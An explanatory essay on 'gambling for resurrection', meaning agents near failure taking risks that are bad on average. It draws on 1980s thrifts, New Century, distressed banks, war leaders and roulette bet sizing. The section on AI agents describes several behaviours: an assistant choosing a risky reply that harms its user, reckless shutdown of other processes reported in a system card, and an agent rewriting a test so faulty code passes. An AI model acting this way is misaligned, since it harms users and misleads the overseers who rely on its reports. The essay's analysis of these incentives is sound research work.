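# Gambling for resurrection: why agents facing failure take larger risks, and whether AI agents do the same

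## What gambling for resurrection is

An agent gambles for resurrection when it faces failure and takes a risk that is bad on average, because that risk offers its best chance of escape. Suppose a bank dismisses any trader who ends the year with a loss above $10 million. On the last day of the year, one of its traders is down $12 million. If he closes his positions, he loses his job. He can also place one more bet, which has a 20% chance of making $5 million and an 80% chance of losing $5 million. The bet costs the bank $3 million on average, but it is the trader's only way to keep his job. If he loses the bet, he is no worse off, because he would have been dismissed anyway.

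Gambling for resurrection requires four conditions. The trader is so far behind that careful action can no longer get him to the required result in time. A result that would save him is still within reach. His own losses are limited, so past some point further losses hurt only the bank. And the bet is bad on average for whoever bears the losses beyond that point. If the trader were down only $6 million, he would refuse the same bet, since doing nothing would keep him safe and the bet would get him dismissed four times in five. If he were down $30 million, this bet could not save him and he would have no reason to place it, though he might look for a larger one at longer odds. If the bet made money on average, the bank would want him to take it.

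### Where the term comes from

The phrase grew out of the collapse of the American savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) guaranteed the deposits. About 85% of the roughly 3,750 insured thrifts had negative earnings in 1981, according to *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991). A surge in interest rates had wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices, but regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open. Garcia argued in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One* that the insurer's own shortage of money kept regulators from taking the necessary action.

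Economists had several names for what followed. *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (Kane, 1987) described "zombie" thrifts, and *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (Kane, 1989) described "endgame gambles" and "go-for-broke gambles". In August 1989, the Los Angeles Times article *S&L Regulatory System Still Flawed* described a one-way bet: "Heads they win; tails the taxpayers lose." It added that the bet is one-way only when the institution is insolvent or nearly so, which is why the problem became serious only years after researchers had spotted the flaw.

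In a paper presented in May 1990, Romer and Weingast put "gambling for resurrection" in quotation marks, as an existing label. Their account has all the parts of the trader's case. An insolvent thrift made a high-risk investment. If the investment failed, the owners had little or nothing left to lose, and the insurer, backed by taxpayers, would cover the additional loss. If it succeeded, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the gains. Romer and Weingast argued that this was allowed because Congress had pressed regulators to leave failing thrifts alone. An agent can gamble this way only if it is still in control after failing, which means that whoever could remove it has not yet done so.

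The wording was not yet fixed when *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) listed "gambling on resurrection" and "fourth-quarter football" among economists' nicknames for the strategy. The term reached political science when *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applied it to heads of state who continue a losing war because ending it would remove them from office.

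### Averages, spread and who pays

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the trader's bet, that is 0.2 × $5 million − 0.8 × $5 million = −$3 million. Variance is how widely the outcomes spread around that average. The bet has a lot of variance, while closing the positions has none.

Variance matters to the trader because his payoff differs in shape from the bank's. The bank loses a dollar for every dollar he loses, but his own payoff is the same for every loss beyond $10 million and jumps once the loss shrinks to that level. Near his current loss, his payoff is convex, meaning it rises faster for gains than it falls for losses, so a wider spread of outcomes raises its average.

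*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models this for political leaders. In the model, a leader cares only about staying in office, and stays if more than half of a group of supporters back her. Each is more likely to do so the better the outcome of the war, which is measured from 0 to 1. Her chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve, which the paper approximates as Φ[√n(s − ½)], where n is the number of people in the group, s is the probability that any one of them supports her, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the group has 200 people and s equals the outcome of the war. A leader heading for a certain outcome of 0.4 has about an 8% chance of keeping office. An even gamble between 0.3 and 0.5 has the same average outcome but raises her chance to about 25%. If she is heading for 0.6 instead, her chance is about 92%, and an even gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 would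 cut it to about 75%. So she seeks risk when the war is going badly and avoids it when the war is going well, even though her desire for office is the same. At 0.4, the advantage of gambling is large enough that she would accept a somewhat worse average outcome for her country.

This is a conflict between a principal and an agent. The agent is the person, firm or AI system that makes the decisions, and the principal is the person or body the agent acts for, who bears much of the result. The conflict can be hard to remove, because the arrangement that produces it may exist for a good reason. Downs and Rocke point out that voters usually know much less than the head of state about whether a war was a sensible idea, so they have to judge by how it turned out. Removing leaders whose wars fail deters reckless leaders from starting wars, but it also gives a leader whose war is already failing a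 reason to keep fighting, even when a well-informed principal would stop.

The gambler can also be someone who didn't cause the original losses. Kane applied the same reasoning to officials running deposit-insurance funds, who could either admit a hidden insolvency or cover it up and hope to move to a better job before anyone noticed. In his numerical example, leaving undetected is worth twice as much to an official's career as honest reform, and three times as much as a collapse while he is in office. Covering up is then the better choice for him unless the chance of leaving undetected falls below one in four. Kane assumes that officials are wholly self-interested and consider only the next period, so the example illustrates the incentive but doesn't estimate how officials behave.

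### The same structure in AI agents

This arithmetic does not depend on the agent being human. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that scores each outcome. The agent has a budget, b, which rises and falls with the rewards it receives, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. Because it can never lose more than it has left, an outcome with reward R counts for the agent as the larger of R and −b, but the human principal may still bear the full R.

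In one example, a user will end the conversation with an AI assistant once the user's accumulated satisfaction runs out. One round remains, the satisfaction budget is 10, and the assistant can choose among three replies.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Average without the floor | Average for the agent at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
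| Extreme, very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the agent picks the extreme one because the disaster it risks counts as a loss of only 10. The agent maximises its average result and has no built-in preference for risk, but the floor on losses raises the extreme answer's average. The extreme answer has the higher average at any budget below 50, and the moderate answer does at any budget above 50, so the agent's preference depends only on its budget.

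Agents near the floor do not always take larger risks. When more rounds lie ahead, an agent that runs out of budget also forfeits everything it could have earned later. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this favours actions that keep the agent going. An agent close to the floor may therefore become reckless or very careful, depending on how much it could still earn. The size of the gamble also matters. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) proves that an agent certain to finish at or below its floor can accept every gamble without loss. But if the agent has some chance of finishing above the floor, then under general assumptions limited liability does not make small losing gambles attractive. A small bet rarely lifts an agent above the floor, so the floor encourages large bets instead.

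The question is now most pressing for language-model agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or a trading account. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes such systems as making decisions and taking actions on behalf of users, which makes the user the principal. Developers train many of these agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in training or in testing. The reward for a rollout is often pass-fail, meaning that it depends only on whether the model completed the task, so every way of failing earns the same reward. A model that can no longer complete the task by careful means then has incentives very similar to those created by the trader's contract.

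### Three families of explanation

One explanation for why a losing agent takes larger risks is that its incentives make the gamble in its interest. This explanation applies to the trader, the leader in Goemans and Fey's model and the AI assistant. In Goemans and Fey's model, institutions produce the whole effect, and the same person would behave differently under a different rule for keeping office. Goemans and Fey say explicitly that their leaders do not seek or avoid risk for psychological reasons.

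Other explanations hold that losing changes the agent's taste for risk. People tend to experience outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they started with. After a loss, they may be attracted to a bet that could win everything back, even when nothing protects them from losing more. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found similar reasoning in text that language models produced while playing simulated slot-machine games. The reasoning that most consistently accompanied riskier conditions was that losses must be recovered. This text may or may not reflect a preference that determines the models' bets.

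Selection can make gambling common even among agents who neither calculate its benefits nor have a taste for risk. Imagine a hundred traders who have all passed the limit. Fifty close their positions and lose their jobs. The other fifty place the bet described above, and about ten of them keep their jobs. Everyone left from the group has gambled, so a newcomer who imitates them will learn to gamble, even if they placed their bets at random. Reinforcement learning can work similarly. If the only rollouts that earn reward from a hopeless position are those in which a reckless shortcut happened to succeed, training will make the shortcut more likely.

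The families can overlap in a single case, but they call for different remedies. A better contract should stop a trader with bad incentives from gambling, though it may do little for someone desperate to get back to even. If selection is the cause, the remedy is to change which attempts survive or earn reward.

### How to recognise it

All three families predict that an agent offered the same options will take more risk when it is further behind, so that is the test. The trader meets this test because he refuses the bet when he is down $6 million but takes it when he is down $12 million.

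The words "the same options" matter because an agent that is behind has often run out of safe choices, so its actions may look riskier only because nothing else is left. Comparisons between different agents are also weak evidence, because reckless agents lose more often and are therefore more common among those who are behind. The cleanest evidence comes from putting the same agent, or agents assigned at random, in better and worse positions and then offering them an identical choice. This is rarely possible outside the laboratory. The answer can't be assumed even for troubled banks, whose behavior has been called gambling for resurrection for decades. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed banks took steps to reduce their risk.

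The test separates gambling for resurrection from constant recklessness. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, which reports that the model occasionally took "reckless measures to complete tasks". In one case it believed that a process it had started was broken, and shut down other processes along with it. An agent that is stuck might well behave this way, but a single episode cannot show whether the model would have done the same with the task going smoothly. If it would have, being behind does not explain the behavior.

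Persisting with a failing plan is also different from gambling for resurrection. A trader who stubbornly holds a losing position is not necessarily increasing his risk, and a language-model agent that runs the same broken command thirty times is just wasting effort. War is a harder case, because continuing to fight is itself risky when the alternative is a settlement. Stronger evidence of gambling in war is a choice that widens the range of possible outcomes. Goemans and Fey give the example of a commander who strips soldiers from one part of the front to break through at another, risking an enemy breakthrough where the line is now thin.

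Finally, some misconduct by failing agents involves no gamble. Akerlof and Romer argued that many owners of thrifts were not betting on recovery. Suppose a thrift is truly worth V, but lax rules allow its owner to pay himself M. If M is greater than V, he can borrow against the government guarantee, take M and let the thrift default. His gain does not depend on luck. As evidence, Akerlof and Romer noted that some of these thrifts did not have borrowers fill out applications, which is hard to explain if the owner hoped the loans would be repaid. A software agent would be doing something similar if it rewrote a test so that its faulty program passed, in a setting where nobody would check. Such cheating may well become more frequent as honest attempts fail, so a rising rate of it does not by itself show that the agent is gambling, which would require it to accept a real chance of making matters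 worse.

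## Insolvent banks and losing war leaders

### What the owners of an insolvent bank can lose

A bank owes its depositors a fixed sum, and its owners keep whatever is left. If its assets are worth V and its debts are D, the owners' share is V − D. But the owners have limited liability, so they don't have to cover the shortfall when D is greater than V. They therefore receive max(V − D, 0), the larger of V − D and zero. If a government fund insures the deposits, the fund pays the shortfall.

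Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. If its assets stay at 95, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 5. But the bank can take a gamble that will leave it with assets of 115 with probability 0.3 and 60 with probability 0.7. The average is 76.5, which is 18.5 less than the bank has now. The owners get 15 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it is worth 4.5 to them on average. The insurer pays 40 if the gamble fails, or 28 on average, which is 23 more than it would pay without the gamble.

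Economists call this kind of payoff an option. The owners have the right, but not the duty, to pay off the deposits and keep the assets, and that right is worth more when the value of the assets could rise or fall by more. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) traces this view of deposit insurance to Robert Merton's 1977 work.

The gamble can also appeal to the owners of a solvent bank. It adds 20 to the assets or takes away 35. If the assets exceed the deposits by E, the owners keep E by not gambling. If they gamble, they get 0.3 × (E + 20) on average, as long as E is below 35. Gambling is therefore better for them when E is less than about 8.6. They would gamble with assets of 105 but not with assets of 110.

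Ordinary lenders have a reason to prevent this because they would bear the losses, but insured depositors have no such reason. Kane describes Ohio in the mid-1980s, where a state-sponsored fund insured about 70 thrifts and six others had no insurance. One uninsured thrift publicised its caution, demanding 35% equity on its mortgage loans and never lending for more than 15 years. It gained deposits while state-insured thrifts elsewhere were losing them.

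### Failing thrifts in the 1980s

Kane used sworn depositions and legislative hearings to trace how the Ohio fund and a similar one in Maryland collapsed in 1985. The largest thrift in the Ohio fund, Home State Savings Bank, lost $145 million through its dealings with a corrupt securities firm, E.S.M. State examiners had discovered the problem in 1980, when the losses were still small, and recommended strong action. But successive heads of the state agency settled for agreements that Home State could ignore and allowed it to open new branches. The insurance fund approved every dividend Home State asked to pay. In Maryland, several large thrifts with little or no net worth offered high interest rates to attract deposits, then lent the money to speculative property developments.

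This is good evidence that regulators waited and that failing thrifts took large risks while they did, but weaker evidence about the owners' motives. Kane studied these thrifts because their insurance funds had collapsed, so his account includes little about insolvent thrifts that behaved cautiously. Fraud also caused much of the damage, and in Maryland it had destroyed the thrifts' net worth in the first place.

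Comparing thrifts with different kinds of owners tests the incentive more directly. Stock thrifts have shareholders, who collect the gains from a successful gamble, while mutual thrifts have no separate shareholders. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that the profits of stock thrifts varied more than those of mutual thrifts in 1982–88, and that thrifts invested more in risky assets when they converted from mutual to stock ownership. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* reports that mutual thrifts failed at a much lower rate than stock thrifts in 2007–13, after accounting for local economic shocks and other differences between them. Both results are consistent with shareholders' incentive to gamble, but they don't show that thrifts took more risk because they had fallen behind. Stock thrifts may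 take more risk at all times, and a thrift that already wants to take risks has a reason to convert.

### New Century's loans

A more direct test is to watch one lender's choices as its position gets worse. New Century Financial Corporation was the second-largest subprime mortgage lender in the United States. It lent mainly to people with weak credit and went bankrupt in 2007. New Century sold most of its loans, but by 2005 it was keeping about a fifth of them. Many of these had a fixed interest rate, at least for the first two years, while the company financed them with debt whose interest rate could rise. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in June 2004. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2010), in *Going for broke*, roughly estimated that the increase would cut the value of New Century's fixed-rate loans by $270 million, or about a fifth of the company's equity.

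They studied a random fifth of New Century's loan records, covering about 740,000 applications. Until 2003, the company made almost no loans that postponed repayment of the amount borrowed. From 2004 it made many, and they eventually made up about 35% of its lending. The first were interest-only loans, on which the monthly payment jumped when the interest-only period ended, typically after two years. Many borrowers could handle the higher payment only by refinancing, which was difficult unless their house had gained value. Among loans made in 2004, an interest-only loan was 8.5 percentage points more likely to default where house prices grew slowly. The average default rate for these loans was 12.8%.

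If house prices collapsed, the loans New Century already held would bankrupt it. Its shareholders would then get nothing, however well or badly the new loans did. They therefore had a reason to prefer new loans that paid off when house prices kept rising. Landier and colleagues express this with two numbers. The first, β, measures how strongly a new loan's return moves with the return on the existing portfolio, R. The other, α, is the average return on the new loan when R is zero. Shareholders judge the loan by

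α + β × E[R | the company survives],

where the last term is the average return on the existing portfolio, counting only the cases in which the company survives. Leaving out the disasters raises that average. For New Century in 2004, with an assumed bankruptcy risk of only 3%, Landier and colleagues put it at 6%. Shareholders would then prefer a loan to cash even if its α was five percentage points below the safe interest rate, provided that β was above 0.83.

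Unlike a general appetite for risk, this predicts that New Century would have lent more in places where house prices moved together with prices in its existing markets. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2012) reported in *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis* that it did, and that it also made more of its interest-only loans there.

New Century may not have been reacting to its own troubles, because its competitors moved into similar loans at about the same time. Rising interest rates and expensive houses gave borrowers everywhere a reason to want lower initial payments, and New Century made these loans most often in expensive areas. Landier and colleagues reply that lenders that held more of their own loans in 2003, and were therefore more exposed to the rate increases, made more of the new loans in 2005. But this comparison covers only a few companies. The share of profits New Century paid out as dividends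 also rose from 6% until 2003 to 95% in early 2005, which Landier and colleagues treat as a sign of distress. A simpler explanation is that New Century became a real estate investment trust in 2004, and US tax law requires such trusts to pay out at least 90% of their taxable income.

### Gambling or looting

Black (2015), a former thrift regulator, argues in *The Worst of the Worst of the Worst* that New Century was committing "accounting control fraud" rather than gambling. In this kind of fraud, a lender grows very fast by making bad loans at high interest rates, borrows heavily and sets aside too little money for losses. It reports large profits and its executives collect pay based on them, although the firm is certain to collapse later. Black cites a court-appointed examiner's report, in which New Century's chief credit officer said that the company had "no standard for loan quality"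 in 2004. By the end of 2006, the rate at which borrowers defaulted on their first few payments had reached almost 15%. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged three former executives with civil fraud in 2009, and they settled for about $1.5 million.

This is close to the looting that Akerlof and Romer described. In their full model, a looter does not care whether the firm's investments make money and picks whichever assets let him take out the most now. Like a gambler, he may buy assets that lose money on average, but he does not need any of them to succeed. Even the owners of a healthy thrift will bankrupt it on purpose if the rules let them take out more than it is worth.

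One of their examples is a 1988 trade between Southmark Corporation and a thrift it owned, San Jacinto Savings and Loan. Southmark gave the thrift a group of companies in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the deal. By 1990 it was clear that the companies had a negative value.

Landier and colleagues argue that New Century was not looted, because its founders owned so many shares that they had a lot to lose from a collapse. The founders' stake rose in value from $42 million in 2001 to $147 million in 2005, and they sold fewer shares than they received. Black replies that fictional profits had inflated the share price, and that looting had been more likely at thrifts whose executives owned most of the company. He says he and his fellow regulators examined every failed thrift and found no case of gambling for resurrection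 that fit the economists' model. However, a thrift that gambled and recovered would not be among the failures.

The evidence on New Century doesn't settle the dispute. Akerlof and Romer took careless lending at the thrifts as evidence against gambling, but it is weaker evidence at New Century, which sold about four-fifths of its loans and mainly needed those loans to find buyers. The company's preference for regions where it was already exposed makes sense if it was gambling, and looting doesn't obviously explain it. The executives could also have both gambled and looted. False accounts can help a gambler by keeping creditors and regulators from closing the firm before the bet pays off.

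### What distressed banks do on average

Home State and New Century attracted attention because they ended in disaster, whereas Ben-David and colleagues studied all US commercial banks that filed regulatory reports in 1985–94 and 2005–14, almost 16,000 in the first period and more than 8,000 in the second. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on both equity as a share of assets and the Z-score, which compares a bank's equity and profits with how much its profits vary. The usual failure rate was about 2%, and distressed banks were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years.

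On average, these banks reduced their borrowing and risk, even though the owners' option gave them a reason to increase both. In 1985–94, distressed banks shrank their assets by 8.3% and their deposits by 9.3% over the following year, compared with other banks, and cut dividends by about a quarter. They paid slightly lower interest on deposits, whereas in the usual account of the thrift crisis, failing institutions offered high rates to attract money. Their equity rose by about 0.8 percentage points as a share of assets, a large increase from an average of 4.3%, and their profits became less variable. The results for 2005–14 were similar, although equity ratios improved only about half as much during the financial crisis. Loans to the banks' own executives also fell, which is evidence against one form of looting.

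Banks that fail drop out of the data, so the survivors might have been the careful ones. Ben-David and colleagues checked this by measuring changes over a single quarter, too short a time for many banks to fail, and found much the same pattern. Banks that later failed had also been cutting assets and staff. In 1985–94, however, the banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than other distressed banks, which is consistent with some of them raising money to gamble.

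These results weaken the claim that troubled banks usually gamble, but they are less informative about the thrifts that inspired it, because the data cover commercial banks but not thrifts. The average distressed bank also still had positive equity on its books, so its owners had something to lose. Ben-David and colleagues think a minority of banks probably did gamble, which an average can hide. Other studies they review disagree with one another. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen concluded that US banks tended to make their investments riskier after their share prices slumped. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap found that about a third of Italian banks recovered after large drops in profit, and that those that did had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

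### The dispute over 2022

The argument revived when interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and long-term bonds lost value. Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, estimated that a rise of that size would cost US banks about $2 trillion. Banks can protect themselves with hedges, contracts that gain value when bonds lose it. But more than three-quarters of the banks in the largest sample made no material use of interest rate swaps, a standard hedge, and riskier banks hedged less as rates rose. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and only 0.4% a year later. A weak bank could take a profit by selling hedges that had gained value, in effect betting that rates would soon fall. If rates kept rising, the deposit insurer might bear the loss. Granja and colleagues say only that they "speculate"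 that some vulnerable banks were gambling for resurrection in this way.

In *Underwater*, Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery (2026) tracked individual bonds at banks with at least $100 billion in assets and reached a different conclusion. In 2021, these banks bought bonds worth up to 20% of their portfolios each quarter. For most of 2022–23 they bought only 3–4% a quarter, and they chose bonds that were less sensitive to interest rates, which is not what a bank seeking more risk would do. Accounting rules help explain why they rarely sold the risky bonds they already owned. Most banks can keep a fall in a bond's price out of their profits and regulatory capital until they sell the bond. Banks were eight to nine times more likely to sell a bond trading above its book value than one trading below it. The rules also made it hard to hedge complicated mortgage bonds.

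Both accounts may be right, because they concern different actions. A bank that keeps a bond to avoid admitting a loss isn't taking a new gamble, but one that sells its hedges is increasing its exposure, which inertia can't explain. Silicon Valley Bank removed its hedges during a year in which its bonds were losing value, so it fits gambling for resurrection better than the average large bank does. Its managers may still have believed that rates were about to fall, which would have made the bet attractive to them even without deposit insurance.

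Banks also reclassified nearly $1 trillion of securities so that further price falls would not appear on their balance sheets. Granja and colleagues estimate that this hid $175 billion of losses, and find that fragile banks were more likely to do it. Hiding losses can keep a failing bank open long enough to gamble, although the reclassification is not itself a gamble.

### Why many troubled banks hold back

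The formula for the owners' payoff leaves out what the bank could earn in future. Take the bank with assets of 95 and deposits of 100 again, and suppose that its customers, branches and licence are worth another 20 as long as it survives. Economists call this 20 the bank's franchise value. If the bank doesn't gamble, the owners' stake is worth 95 + 20 − 100 = 15. If it gambles, they get 35 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, or 10.5 on average, so they are better off not gambling. They would want to gamble only if the franchise value were below about 13.6.

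Franchise value could explain why similar losses make some banks cautious and others reckless. Gan (2004) argued that after a shock wipes out their profits, banks tend to take either as little risk as they can or as much as they can, depending on their franchise value, and applied this argument to Texas thrifts. If most distressed banks still have a business worth saving, average risk will fall even while the others gamble heavily.

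Supervision matters too. After a 1991 law required supervisors to intervene early, distressed banks raised their equity ratios by over 50% more than before, although this difference had disappeared by 2005–14. But the threat of closure can also make gambling more attractive. If the owners of the bank in the example are sure that supervisors will close it unless it recovers, holding still is worth nothing to them, while the gamble remains worth 10.5.

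Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders. A shareholder can spread his money over many companies, while a manager can lose her job and reputation if a single bank fails. She may become less cautious once failure looks certain, since a risky project may then be her only chance of keeping the job. Managers' caution gave the thrift industry less protection in the 1980s, when new rules allowed one person to own a whole thrift. Akerlof and Romer argue that abuses are easier when owners control their managers tightly.

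### Leaders of losing wars

A political leader's losses can be limited in much the same way, because once a defeat is bad enough to remove her from office, a worse one can't remove her again. This can give her an incentive to gamble when she is losing a war. In Downs and Rocke's model, voters can't easily remove that incentive. If they forgive bad results, a losing leader can withdraw more safely, but starting a war also becomes less risky for her. Punishing every bad result may make leaders too frightened to fight a necessary war. Voters may therefore be right to accept a rule that sometimes makes leaders gamble. The model explains how the incentive can arise, but not how often leaders act on it.

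Hein Goemans's book *War and Punishment* (2000) also considers what happens to leaders after they lose office. Some retire, while others are exiled, imprisoned or killed. Goemans argues that the danger of these punishments depends on the regime.

| Regime | After a moderate defeat | After a disastrous defeat | Incentive when losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Leader probably loses office but is otherwise safe | Leader loses office and may face worse | Settle |
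| Highly repressive dictatorship | Leader can probably hold on by force | Leader probably loses office and faces exile, prison or death | Settle before defeat becomes a disaster |
| Partly repressive regime | Leader probably loses office and faces exile, prison or death | The same | Fight on for a victory |

Leaders of partly repressive regimes are too weak to crush the opposition after a small defeat, and the opposition is angry enough to do more than vote them out. Such leaders gain little by limiting the defeat. Goemans predicts that they will even demand more from the enemy as the war gets worse, because only large gains could compensate the population for its sacrifices. In models where leaders care only about office, a losing democratic leader may gamble too, but Goemans expects her to settle because life after office is tolerable.

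Germany in the First World War is Goemans's main example of a partly repressive regime. It had elections and political parties, but the parliament did not control the government, and Germany's leaders feared that a disappointing peace would lead to revolution. Goemans finds that they increased their demands after their prospects worsened. They also made choices that widened the range of possible outcomes. In January 1917 they decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war, which it did in April. In the spring of 1918, the army used up much of its remaining strength on offensives in France, before American troops could arrive in full force. The offensives gained ground but did not defeat the Allies. In November Germany signed an armistice and the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands.

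The German case fits the theory well, but it has other explanations. The head of the naval staff had predicted that the submarine campaign would force Britain to seek peace within five months. Anyone who believed him could have thought the campaign a good bet for Germany as well as for its leaders. The leaders' later fates also varied more than the theory suggests. Paul von Hindenburg headed the army during both decisions, and Germans still elected him president in 1925. He could not have known this in 1917, so it doesn't refute the theory, which depends on what leaders expected at the time.

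In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) tested a related argument on many countries. In their model, leaders concede more to avoid a war if its outcome has less effect on their hold on office, and if losing office is less dangerous. They found that war outcomes had relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stayed in power, and that these leaders fared relatively well after leaving office. The model also predicted which types of non-democratic regime were more likely to be involved in wars. These results support the idea that leaders respond to their personal risks, but they are mostly evidence about whether countries go to war, and less about how leaders behave once they are losing.

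Sarah Croco's *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) compares leaders who are responsible for a war with leaders who inherited it. She counts a leader as culpable if he was in power when his country entered the war, or had political ties to the leader who was. Croco argues that citizens punish mainly the culpable leaders for a bad result, so those leaders have a stronger reason to hold out for a good one. Her data on leaders in wars between states broadly support this.

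Comparing new leaders with their predecessors is useful because a new leader can take over the same war with less to lose personally from ending it. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, when France had been fighting in Algeria for more than three years. He accepted Algerian independence in 1962 and stayed in office until 1969. But new leaders are not chosen at random, and some come to power because people want the war to end. Leaders who inherit a war also don't always end it quickly. Richard Nixon took over the Vietnam War from a president of the rival party and kept American forces fighting for four more years.

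Some leaders lose badly and keep their jobs, which is a harder problem for the argument. Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in six days in June 1967. Nasser announced his resignation, withdrew it after mass demonstrations, and remained president until he died in 1970. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for twelve more years after a US-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991. Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri, by contrast, lost power within days of his army's surrender in the Falkland Islands in 1982.

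Leaders who can survive a defeat have a reason to stop before it gets worse. Saddam accepted a ceasefire while he still had enough troops to crush the uprisings that followed, as Goemans would expect of a highly repressive dictator. But this explanation works only if the defeat was moderate, and losing most of an army in a few weeks might well count as a disaster. The theory can be tested only if researchers classify defeats by their terms and costs, without looking at whether the leader survived.

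The leaders who stayed in power after a defeat may also be unusual, because those who expect to stay in power should be the most willing to accept defeat. Their survival therefore doesn't show that others could have settled safely. A leader who fought on and lost power may have been right that an earlier peace would have removed him too. Letters and minutes from the time sometimes show what a leader expected, which a list of wars and removals doesn't record.

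## Bet sizing with a target and a deadline

Bankers and war leaders choose how much to risk as well as whether to gamble. The best bet size depends on the agent's goal. Casino games are a good example because the odds are known.

### One large bet or many small ones

Suppose a gambler has $50 and needs $100 by tonight to repay a dangerous lender. Any smaller sum is no better for her than nothing, much as a nearly finished task earns an AI model nothing under a pass-fail reward. She can bet on red at an American roulette table, where she wins the amount of her stake with probability 18/38 and loses it with probability 20/38.

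If she bets $1 at a time until she has either $100 or nothing, the gambler's ruin formula gives her chance of success:

(r^S − 1) / (r^M − 1)

S, the number of bets her starting money would cover, is 50. M, the number her target would cover, is 100, and r, the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it, is 10/9. Since (10/9)^50 is about 194 and (10/9)^100 is about 37,649, her chance of reaching the target is about (194 − 1)/(37,649 − 1), or 0.5%. In *The Gambler's Ruin*, Norton (2022) compares this with staking the whole $50 on one spin, which succeeds about 47% of the time.

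| Stake per spin | Chance of reaching $100 | Average total staked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5% | $940 | $49.49 |
| $5 | 26% | $459 | $24.15 |
| $10 | 37% | $245 | $12.87 |
| $50 | 47% | $50 | $2.63 |

She loses an average of 1/19 of each dollar she stakes, whatever the size of the bet. She always finishes with $100 or nothing, so if her bets add up to T dollars on average, her chance of success is (50 − T/19)/100. She can raise that chance only by staking less in total, so one large bet is better than many small ones, which add up to more.

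Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that in any unfavourable even-money game, no strategy gives the gambler a better chance of reaching her target than bold play. In bold play, she stakes everything she has or the amount she still needs, whichever is smaller. With $75 she would stake $25, and if she lost she would stake the remaining $50, which gives her a 72% chance of reaching the target. With $25 she would have to win twice in a row, and her chance would be 22%.

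Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* shows that other strategies can do equally well. A gambler who has $60 and wants $100 could stake $40 at once. She could instead start by staking $10, playing boldly with only the money she has above $50 and risking the last $50 only if she loses the rest. Both plans give her the same chance of reaching $100, so a few modest bets don't show that a gambler is being careful.

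In a favourable game, small bets are better. If the casino had $50 and wanted $100, it would succeed 99.5% of the time with $1 bets but 53% of the time with a single $50 bet. In a fair game, its chance would be 50% whatever the size of its bets.

Limiting the size of each bet can leave whoever covers the gambler's losses worse off. A limit of $10 per spin would cut her best chance of reaching the target from 47% to 37%, but it would raise her average loss from $2.63 to $12.87 because she would play for longer. The limit helps only if it persuades her not to play, or if someone also limits the total she can lose.

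A limit can also make it better to stake less than the maximum, as Schweinsberg (2004) explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Suppose the gambler has $49, needs $100 and can stake at most $30 on each bet. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19, and three wins in a row would take her to at most $98. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins in a row could take her to exactly $100. When the chance of winning each bet is small enough, staking $29 is better.

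### Doubling after each loss

In the betting system called the martingale, a player doubles her stake after each loss and stops after her first win. The win recovers everything she has lost and leaves her ahead by her first stake. Suppose she starts with $1 on red and has enough money for ten bets.

| Bet | Stake | Already lost | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $0 | 100% |
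| 2 | $2 | $1 | 52.6% |
| 3 | $4 | $3 | 27.7% |
| 4 | $8 | $7 | 14.6% |
| 5 | $16 | $15 | 7.7% |
| 6 | $32 | $31 | 4.0% |
| 7 | $64 | $63 | 2.1% |
| 8 | $128 | $127 | 1.1% |
| 9 | $256 | $255 | 0.59% |
| 10 | $512 | $511 | 0.31% |

She wins $1 about 99.84% of the time. About once in 613 attempts she loses all ten bets, which costs her $1,023. On average she loses 67 cents, compared with 5 cents for a single $1 bet. Doubling makes the average worse because it adds unfavourable bets. With a fair coin the average would be zero. As Siegrist shows, no betting system can turn an unfavourable game into one that pays on average.

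The martingale is bold play by someone who needs only a little more than she has. A player with $1,023 who must reach $1,024 needs $1, so she stakes $1. If she keeps losing, she needs and stakes $2, then $4, and so on up to $512. Doubling is therefore the best plan for that target, even though it loses money on average.

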